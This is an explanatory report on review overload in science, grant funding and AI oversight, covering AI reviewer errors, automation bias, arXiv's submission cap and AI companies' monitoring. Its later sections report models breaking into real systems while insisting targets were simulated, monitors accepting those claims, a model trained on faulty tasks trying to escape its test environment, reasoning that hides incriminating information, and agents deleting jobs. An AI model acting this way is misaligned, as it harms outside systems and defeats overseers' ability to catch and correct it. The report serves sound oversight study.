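Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models from Google did, so mixing companies made little difference. Adding weaker models brought in more independent evidence, but the resulting panel of 11 was slightly less accurate on the main test than the three leading models alone. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make several accurate models look wrong at once.

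*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting exaggerates the problem, though, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Code review provides more direct evidence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write programs for 116 tasks, then review and correct their own or each other's programs without running them. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests.

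| Model that wrote the program | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's programs didn't improve when Claude reviewed them, and they got worse when GPT-5.5 did, because it broke 13 that had passed and repaired only three that had failed. But GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own programs, so self-review can help. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence. Newer models have replaced both, and the exact figures will have changed.

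In a smaller experiment, reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written documents and programs. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. Song also lacked the raw output for the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

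Errors can also pass from one stage of review to the next. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. If one AI labels a software flaw harmless and a second AI sees that label before assessing the flaw, the second may agree partly because of the label. A review body can avoid this by withholding the first verdict until the second AI has given its own.

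### When people agree with the machine

Most plans for AI reviewing leave a person in charge, which is a safeguard only if that person sometimes overrules the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the AI didn't flag.

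The effect can be very large. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Right suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so the gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones. Still, experience clearly offered only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

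A trial of AI help in diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples looks far more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in 5,264 AI-assisted readings, readers changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times and abandoned a right diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI only 12 times.

The harm was small mainly because the AI was so rarely wrong. It made a mistake in 120 readings, and in 93 of those the reader's final diagnosis matched the mistake. In 81 of the 93, the reader had already been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the reader had been right alone and switched to the AI's wrong answer. Readers had also been right alone in at most 27 more readings, the ones where their final diagnosis didn't match the AI's. So when readers who had been right alone saw a wrong suggestion, they switched at least 31%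 of the time (12 of 39). An equally trusting reviewer would do much more harm with a less accurate AI, or with one that somebody had learned to fool.

Keeping a person involved doesn't always improve accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A human signature may still be worth having because it makes somebody responsible, but a review body shouldn't assume that the person signing will catch the AI's mistakes.

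*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. AI explanations are a less dependable way to reduce reliance. They can make people more trusting, and they help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

Reviewers save no time if they assess every finding before seeing the AI's verdict. An overloaded body could instead require this for only a random sample of findings and show reviewers the verdict at the start for the rest. If reviewers overrule the AI in 10% of the sample but only 2% of the other findings, they are probably accepting verdicts they would have rejected on their own.

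## Should institutions limit submissions or add reviewing capacity?

An overloaded review body that can't hand all its work to AI has to take in fewer findings or spend more hours reviewing them. A limit on submissions can take effect immediately, but it turns away good work along with bad. Extra reviewers take longer to find, and somebody has to pay them or persuade them to volunteer.

### How cheap papers can drive reviewers away

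AI could reduce the amount of research that reviewers properly check even if nobody submits an extra paper. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) uses a mathematical model of peer review with a fixed number of researchers to show how this could happen.

The researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor can see only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious it is. Broader papers take more effort to produce. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. The reviewers are volunteers who give more time if they expect each hour to establish more knowledge.

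Effort helps to separate strong researchers from weak ones because strong researchers have more to gain from a thorough review. Suppose ambitious papers get more thorough reviews than modest ones. The extra scrutiny is worth 20 points to a strong researcher but only 10 to a weak one, whose claims are less likely to survive it. If an ambitious paper takes 12 points more effort than a modest one, only the strong researcher will write one. If AI cuts the extra effort to 6 points, both will, and the editor can no longer tell them apart.

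The editor could demand even more ambitious papers until the extra cost was back at 12 points, but reviewers would have to check all the added material. Achim proves that as the cost of producing papers falls towards zero, keeping the same gap in rewards eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed supply can provide. The editor could instead make ambition less rewarding by having reviewers examine ambitious papers more lightly and modest ones more deeply. Reviewers would then spend too little time on the best work and too much on the weakest.

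Past a certain level of technology, the knowledge an editor can get from a given number of review hours stops rising and may fall, however well the editor plans. Each hour of reviewing then achieves less, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours. They stop at the point where:

cost of one more hour = φ × verified knowledge / total review hours

Here φ is the weight reviewers put on contributing to science. When reviewers cut back their hours, they add to the loss of verified knowledge. If the burden of one more hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, this cutback multiplies a small direct loss by 2 / (2 − ε), where ε is the percentage gain in verified knowledge from 1% more review time. With ε at 0.5, a direct loss of 3% becomes a total loss of 4%.

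If the editor could observe quality directly, weak researchers would gain nothing by imitating strong ones. Making papers easier to produce would then never reduce verified knowledge or review time, and could increase both. The harm in this model therefore comes from the editor losing a way to judge papers, and it would occur even if the number of papers stayed the same.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that AI makes papers easier to produce but not to review, that authors and reviewers are different people, and that a paper contributes nothing until somebody reviews it. The first is too pessimistic if AI can check calculations and references. Achim also shows that the decline can level off if the editor ends up treating strong and weak researchers alike. There is no estimate of how easy papers must become to produce before the decline starts, so we can't use the model to determine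 whether science has reached that point.

Reviewers refuse invitations more often than they used to. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so reviewers accepted at least as many in total. Demand seems to have outgrown a fairly steady supply of reviewers, whereas the model predicts that reviewers will withdraw.

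Poor reviewing can also attract more papers. Achim summarises a 2026 model by Bergstrom and Gross in which additional submissions strain reviewers, making their decisions less accurate and encouraging people to submit even more. Suppose an author gains 10 points from publishing a paper and loses 1 point by submitting it. If careful reviewers accept 5% of weak papers, the average gain from submitting one is half a point, so it isn't worth submitting. If hurried reviewers accept 15%, the average gain is 1.5 points, so the author submits it, and the extra papers make reviewers hurry more.

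Making papers easier to write can start this cycle by itself. If AI reduces the effort of submitting to 0.4 points, the weak paper becomes worth sending even to careful reviewers. Fewer submissions or more reviewers could slow the cycle.

### Four new rules at arXiv

The preprint site arXiv, which holds nearly 3 million manuscripts, has relied mostly on limiting submissions. It doesn't peer-review them, but volunteer moderators check that each one is genuine research of interest to its field before it appears.

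arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Growth averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The submissions of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

The first new rule came in late 2025 and covered review articles and position papers in computer science. Authors must now prove that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted the paper. According to The Decoder, such papers used to be rare and good, but AI had made them easy to mass-produce, and many were little more than an "annotated bibliography".

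Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, a university email address was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) attributes the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions.

In May, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work. arXiv allows AI as a research tool, so in practice the ban targets people who haven't checked the output. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as an invented reference or a leftover AI note to fill in the real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) adds that after the ban, some authors must get their papers through peer review before arXiv will accept them, usually for the first three papers.

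Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers per calendar month, with at most three in progress at once. The limit applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, not its co-authors. Moderators had previously slowed down unusually prolific submitters case by case. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

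### The case against the cap

Avasthi (2026), a scientist who has pushed for wider use of preprints, argues that the cap penalizes authors who aren't causing the problem. arXiv attributes much of the strain to a small group of authors but limits everyone. Submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories doubled, yet the same cap applies to all. Avasthi worries about how the cap would affect a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Because rejected papers count towards the limit, authors may also hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down.

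The cap is also easy to evade. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers, and Avasthi points out that paper mills, which produce papers for sale, can do the same. This loophole weakens Avasthi's other objection, because the laboratory with three papers can use it too. The cap is hardest on people who work alone, like the student who wrote every chapter, because they have no co-authors to submit for them.

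Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defends the cap as fair. He says a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). Bad papers also take longer to spot than they used to. Data & Society describes moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now have to read more carefully, because a paper without substance can be fluent and full of citations.

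Avasthi would prefer arXiv to act only against the authors who cause the problem. The one-year ban does that, but moderators need firm evidence against each author. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale. A cap is cruder, but a computer can enforce it without anybody reading the papers.

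Total submissions to arXiv still rose in the cap's first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. That was 4% more than in September, whereas growth of 40% a year would produce a monthly increase of about 3%. One month is too little to judge by, and the total might have been higher without the cap. The number of rejections and support tickets would be a better measure of success than total submissions, because the cap could help moderators by removing the most tiresome submissions even while the total kept rising.

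How much a cap reduces submissions depends on how many papers each person sends. Suppose 950 people send one paper each in a month and another 50 send ten each, for a total of 1,450. A monthly limit of two papers per person would cut the total to 1,050, or by 28%. If 1,450 people sent one paper each, the same limit would not reduce the total. Even the 28% cut would be temporary, because at 40% growth a year the total would be back at 1,450 in about twelve months.

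### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced a similar cap a year before arXiv. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. In the notice announcing the rule, the NIH said that one investigator had submitted more than 40 applications in one round. It also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own original ideas.

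The NIH counts an application against everyone named as a joint leader, which avoids the loophole in arXiv's rule. But a specialist whom many teams want as a joint leader can quickly reach the limit of six applications.

How much a cap on grant applications hurts honest applicants depends on their odds of success. A scientist whose applications each have a 20% chance will win at least one grant out of six about 74% of the time, if the results are independent. With a 10% chance per application, that falls to 47%. A cap therefore hurts most in fields where money is already scarce. A limit on arXiv submissions does less harm, because a scientist with two papers a month to post is already doing well.

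### Other ways to limit submissions

Fees, identity checks, required evidence and duties to review would each keep out different people.

| Measure | Load it reduces most | Legitimate contributors it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Submission fee | Papers with little chance of success | People without funding, and people who gain nothing by reporting |
| Cap per person | Many thin submissions from one sender | Unusually productive people, especially those who work alone |
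| Identity or reputation check | Fraud and throwaway accounts | Newcomers and people without contacts in the field |
| Required evidence | False findings | People who can't share their data or reproduce the problem |
| Duty to review | Shortage of reviewers | Beginners, outsiders and people with no time to spare |

These measures do little to reduce duplicates, since different senders can each pay a fee, pass an identity check and supply evidence for the same finding. Public reporting, which curl and the Linux kernel now use for some flaws, is more likely to help.

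A submission fee discourages people who expect to gain little. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143. For an author who values publication at $2,000, that fee is worth paying only if the paper has at least about a 7% chance of acceptance. For an author who values it at $20,000, perhaps because a job depends on it, the threshold is 0.7%. The fee therefore keeps out people with less money or less at stake, as well as people with weak papers.

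A flat fee also doesn't stop weak authors who still submit from imitating strong ones. Achim proposes a fee that rises with a paper's scope, to replace the effort that AI has removed. In the earlier example, where an ambitious paper now takes only 6 extra points of effort, an additional fee of between 4 and 14 points would deter the weak researcher from writing one but not the strong one. Setting such a fee would be difficult, since a journal would have to decide how much to charge for ambition, and the same fee would burden a rich laboratory less than a poor one.

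Fees would do serious harm in drug safety. A patient gains almost nothing by reporting a side effect, so even a small charge could stop accurate reports.

Caps can also exclude the best contributors. A cap of two reports a month would have kept the security company Aisle from reporting at least 11 of the 35 curl vulnerabilities it found in about a year.

Identity checks would have helped against the invented SQLite flaws, which came from a new account, but they do little about established authors who start submitting many thin papers. arXiv's endorsement rule also moves some of the work to endorsers, who don't have to read a stranger's draft. The rule is harder on independent researchers, who may have nobody to ask for an endorsement, than on researchers at well-known universities, who can ask a colleague.

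Required evidence works best when AI can't easily fake it and a reviewer can check it quickly. A script that reproduces a software fault often meets both conditions. arXiv requires review articles to show proof of acceptance by a journal or conference. That proof is quick to check, but the journal or conference that has to review the paper may be overloaded too. The requirement also makes authors wait for peer review, a delay that preprints are meant to avoid.

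Requiring authors to review other papers increases reviewing capacity in proportion to submissions. If every paper needs three reviews, its authors owe three. Many papers have several authors, so the burden on each person can be small, but a first-year student who writes alone may not be competent to judge anyone else's work.

The duty to review also can't guarantee careful reviews. At ICML, reviewers nominated by authors broke the conference's ban on AI. Rejecting those authors' papers makes the duty harder to evade, but an author can have a paper rejected because of a co-author's misconduct. The idea doesn't work for drug safety, because patients can't assess other people's reports in return for the agency reviewing theirs.

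### Who should pay for more reviewing?

Paying reviewers could add a good deal of capacity. If ICLR 2027 had paid its reviewers $50 an hour, at three hours a review, it would have spent nearly $19 million, or about $460 a paper. Many industrial laboratories could easily afford a fee of that size, but the conference would need to waive it for authors who couldn't, such as students in poor countries, and other authors or sponsors would have to cover the waivers.

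Achim also models a market in which researchers pay for the reviewer time they use. Because they bear the full cost of having their work checked, they no longer have a reason to request reviews that cost more than they are worth to them. In this market, cheaper research raises the total benefit to society after subtracting the costs of producing and reviewing it.

This result requires a contract that specifies how much reviewing the author gets, but it is much easier to measure how long reviewers work than how carefully they work. Reviewers can work slowly if paid by the hour or skim if paid by the report. Achim cites experiments in which reviewers responded to financial and social incentives, so payment can change what they do, but a journal would still have to check the reviews. Higher pay at one journal may also draw experts away from another without adding to total reviewing capacity.

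The case for charging whoever generates the findings is strong, particularly when a company generates them on a large scale. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 4,866 were still unfixed. If each report takes an engineer two to eight hours at $72 an hour, handling them all would cost between $700,000 and $2.8 million. Volunteers are doing much of that work. Having to pay for it would give Anthropic more reason to remove duplicates and trivial findings before sending them.

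Anthropic would have to pay maintainers the same amount whether or not they accepted a finding, since otherwise it would be paying them to confirm its findings. Funding wouldn't immediately provide more people who know the code, because newcomers would need training from maintainers who are already overloaded. Charging every reporter would be a mistake, because an independent researcher who finds one serious flaw has already done the public a favour.

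Sharing work can add capacity without new staff. If a journal rejects a sound paper because it doesn't fit, the reviews could go with the paper to the next journal, which might then need one new reviewer instead of three. Sharing would be most useful where several bodies check the same thing, as the NVD and CISA did. But shared reviews also spread mistakes. Independent committees at NeurIPS disagreed about many of the same papers. An author who gets an unfair review now gets a fresh opinion at the next journal, but might not if the old review came with the paper.

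In Achim's model, better tools can shorten reviews or give the editor information about a paper's quality before review begins. Either improvement leads to at least as much verified knowledge, and reviewers volunteer at least as much time because each hour achieves more. Early information about quality also matters more as papers get easier to produce, because the editor can't rely as much on scope.

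Avasthi thinks arXiv should have built such tools instead of introducing a cap. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools, but staff have to test each one and make it work in a live system. Each tool also soon goes out of date as AI improves and authors adapt. These difficulties make a temporary cap easier to defend, but arXiv hasn't said what would lead it to lift the cap.

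Extra capacity also helps only temporarily if submissions keep growing. At arXiv's recent growth rate, a body that doubled its staff would be as busy as before in about two years. Few volunteer organisations can double their staff repeatedly, so those that can't need to change which submissions a person has to check.

### Organising abundance

Avasthi wants arXiv to stop treating the number of submissions as the problem. Scientists with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that a limit based on volunteers' time keeps real discoveries out of the shared record. A failed experiment or a single figure with its data may be too small for a journal but still save another laboratory months of work. In Avasthi's view, it was always a mistake to expect a person to read every submission, and AI only exposed it sooner.

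Avasthi would sort papers by how much of their evidence others can inspect. Authors would attach raw data, code, laboratory protocols and a record of what AI did. Software would check, for example, whether the statistics can be recalculated from the data. Papers that passed would appear quickly, and those with no evidence that others could inspect would wait for closer examination. Honest researchers produce most of these records anyway, so attaching them takes little extra work, and Avasthi expects them to be much harder to fake on a large scale.

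That advantage may shrink, because CNCF has already received fake demonstrations of software flaws, and a paper mill could similarly fake data. Some honest researchers would also end up in the slow queue, including doctors who can't publish patients' records and mathematicians whose work produces no data.

Another option is to host AI-written papers on a separate site. Price (2026) reports that SocArXiv, a preprint site for social science, turns away work that would fit better elsewhere, and that its policy mentions aiXiv, which accepts papers produced by AI models. Readers can still search AI-written papers on a separate site, where the papers don't add to the workload of SocArXiv's volunteers. This depends on authors being honest about how they wrote their papers, and they have less reason to be if the separate site has a poor reputation.

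Avasthi and Achim disagree most about what an unreviewed paper is worth. In Achim's model it is worth nothing, so publishing more papers that nobody checks can't add to knowledge. Avasthi thinks even a rough result is useful to a specialist who can judge it without help. Both can be right about different readers. An expert looking for a particular measurement may be able to use one from an unreviewed paper, while a doctor deciding how to treat a patient needs someone to have checked the claim first.

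The argument for abundance is strongest for research archives, where a paper can wait until someone needs it. It is much weaker for a serious software flaw or a report of a child in danger, because the harm can continue until somebody acts. Even if thousands of unchecked flaw reports were published with excellent data attached, maintainers would still have to fix the flaws, and attackers could read the same files.

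## Are the bodies that oversee AI facing the same overload?

Inside AI companies, automated monitors flag far more behaviour than staff could read, and AI models do most of the sorting. The public offices that take reports of AI incidents may receive very few for now, because the law requires reports only of serious events and much of the European law doesn't apply yet.

*Clio* (2024), which introduced a tool for summarising conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, noted that people were sending millions of messages a day, far more than any human team could analyse. Companies now also have to watch agents, AI models that work through long tasks by running code and using other software. The record of one task, called a transcript, can cover many hours of work.

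### Fifty transcripts a week

In April 2026 Anthropic described two monitors, both Claude models, that watched the agents its own staff used. One read what the agents wrote, including their reasoning, and flagged 1.2% of it. The other also read the instructions the agents had received, and flagged 1%. A further stage dropped 95% of this second monitor's flags, mostly common kinds of false alarm, and summarised the most worrying of the rest. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

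Anthropic had little evidence of what this triage missed. In one test, staff added five transcripts of staged misbehaviour to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true share of such transcripts that would reach them could be from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both deletions, but neither reached a researcher through the system, probably because the second stage focuses on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic says it would have liked to see both incidents.

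The company did a broader check on the AI systems that monitor its training. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important misses. They had picked a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't rely on the AI's scores. But at 15 minutes per transcript, 50 hours of reading would cover only 200, too few to rule out a problem that affects one in a hundred.

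The monitors don't read everything either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that in August the second monitor read a quarter of the consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic in which a model used tools. If a model misbehaved in 100 sessions of that other traffic, and the monitor sampled one session in 500, it would have an 18% chance of reading at least one of the 100.

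Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. Unless researchers also read more than 50 transcripts a week, they will see a smaller share of what the monitors cover.

### How the flag rate changes staffing

Suppose a monitor reads one million sessions a week and flags 0.1% of them. If a person needs 15 minutes to review each flag, the 1,000 flags take 250 hours, which is a week's work for about six full-time reviewers. The session count is hypothetical, but Anthropic has reported the other three flag rates in this table.

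| Share flagged | Flags per week | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers | Hours if a second stage drops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 750 | 19 | 37.5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 63 | 125 |
| 1.2% | 12,000 | 3,000 | 75 | 150 |

A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would require another six reviewers, even though the monitor would still pass 99.8% of sessions instead of 99.9%.

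The flag rate of Anthropic's second monitor rose more, from 0.3% of traffic early in Mythos Preview's internal use to 1% after Anthropic had the monitor reason before giving a verdict. Some of that increase may have come from changes in what staff were using the model for. The monitor's recall on artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour rose from 92% to 100%. In the example, the same change in flag rate would add 1,750 hours of review a week.

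Anthropic's rates count single exchanges, and a session can contain many, so the table is only a rough guide to the company's workload. But it shows why the company relies on a second stage. At a flag rate of 1%, the second stage reduces the number of reviewers needed by about 60, but reviewers will probably never see any real problem among the 9,500 flags it drops.

Customers who appeal a decision add to the work. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025). If each appeal took 15 minutes to review, the roughly 1,350 that arrived each week would require about eight full-time reviewers.

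### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three safety tests. The tests were hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic had found the three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked in a letter whether the company could now confirm that there were no others. There was a fourth, a break-in from January. Anthropic explains that the search had missed the set of transcripts that included it, and that staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

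The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. People spending 15 minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed 2.3 million hours, or about 1,150 working years.

The four incidents involved seven test runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts came from such a run. That is thousands of times rarer than the cancers radiologists missed in the mammogram experiment. AI reviewers don't get bored, but they can make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. When Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the most worrying incident, they too accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. Another set of monitors, which can block an action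 before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

Fifteen minutes is also far too short to assess such cases properly. In each run, the model actively worked for between 10 and 34 hours. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that their targets were simulated. Researchers later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on the models' own statements, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

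It has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth, partly because that one involved an early version of an older model. METR is independently investigating all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

### A month without new training tasks

Automated safety tests have also created a backlog. Much of a model's training consists of practice tasks scored by software, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic therefore uses automated tools to check tasks before and during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring Anthropic was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged task, and faults began to appear faster than staff could remove or repair them.

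In April Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after repairs. Curl's maintainers also paused their intake, but Anthropic had more control because it makes the tasks itself and could stop producing new ones. It could also move staff, and that spring it temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

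Staff reviewing the flags still dismissed some correct ones as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

To find out what faulty tasks can do, the company trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Eighty faulty tasks together are far more than a few that slip past reviewers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the mistaken dismissals did, but it does give a good reason to take those dismissals seriously.

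### What companies must report

Companies decide which internal findings might need to go to the authorities. At OpenAI, automated monitors, employees and users can all raise an incident, and a response team then works out its cause and impact, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Public offices therefore mostly see the findings that remain after companies have screened them.

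The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. High-risk systems are those used in fields such as employment, education and essential services, or built into certain regulated products.

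The 2026 amendment gives the European Commission's AI Office a larger role. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It will also receive some serious-incident reports. The AI Office would probably supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would normally supervise a similar tool that a small firm built on the same model.

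The California law SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. Its "critical safety incidents" include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. According to the National Law Review, they also include harm from a catastrophic risk and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

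| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | national authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | the AI Office | the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| Deadline | 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
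| Start | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

The EU reporting deadlines for high-risk systems are those in the original 2024 Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules, with an earlier date for stand-alone systems and a later one for AI built into regulated products. Article 73, which requires the reports, is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start on the new dates, so few companies are likely to have to report sooner.

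### Too few reports, or too many?

Anthropic's four incidents probably didn't meet California's definition of a reportable incident. One model deleted a real company's records, but Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries and found no attempt to evade oversight. If break-ins at outside companies fall below the threshold, Cal OES is more likely to receive too few reports from developers than too many.

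The public can also use Cal OES's reporting portal, so AI could make reports easier to produce there too. The statute requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public. This protects its review capacity, though outsiders may be the first to notice what a developer missed or chose not to report. The largest developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). On the three-month schedule, ten companies would send only 40 summaries a year.

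Europe has a greater risk of overload. Breaches of fundamental rights could be much more common than catastrophes, and many more companies sell high-risk systems than train the most powerful models. If a recruitment program wrongly rejected older applicants in ten countries, its provider would have to report to the authority in each country, so ten offices might assess the same fault. The original Act gives each authority seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures. It requires governments to provide adequate staff but doesn't set a number.

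California's caseload should become a little clearer once Cal OES begins publishing anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents, which it must do by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the statute text on CounselStack. To show whether it had enough people to assess the incidents, the office would need to publish not only a count of them but also how many assessors it has, how long each report takes and how many reports are waiting.

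The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting rules are also limited because they apply only once a company knows about an incident. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for seven months, so even a 15-day deadline would not have produced a report before August. A company that searches less will find fewer incidents to report. Penalties for failing to report, which can reach $1 million per violation in California, do little to correct this unless the law also requires companies to search.

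OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. This requirement would probably have covered events like Anthropic's four. It could produce too many reports to review if it included every minor attempt in a test, so Congress would need to say how serious an attempt must be to require notice.

### Searching the past

AI companies have a large advantage over drug regulators because they can search old records for a problem that nobody knew to look for at the time. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for outside contractors also stopped the system from recording flags, so reviewers received none from that traffic, however dangerous it might have been. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without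 the filters.

Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could run a newer model over them. The model flagged 62 that weren't part of authorised attack testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse, ai.rud.is reports. A person could read them in two days at 15 minutes each. The result still depends on how well the model recognises misuse.

Other records were never made. In another case from the August report, an employee's agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against because it wasn't logging that employee's AI use.

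Companies can also give past conversations to a new model and see what it does differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags usually mean less work for reviewers, but they don't prove that a model behaves better. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could by itself lower the number of flags. The company's other tests do suggest that Astra respects security limits more often than Sol.

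Failures that are extremely rare overall can be common in particular settings. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access, and in ten runs (8%) a model acted on its own against real targets. By comparison, there are seven known runs in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. Risky settings like this one are therefore a good place to take extra audit samples.

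Classifying AI failures is harder than classifying drug reactions or software flaws, which have standard vocabularies. Anthropic first described its July incidents mainly as operational failures and later as misalignment, meaning the models' own behaviour was at fault. That reclassification alone could have raised a public count of misalignment incidents from zero to three.

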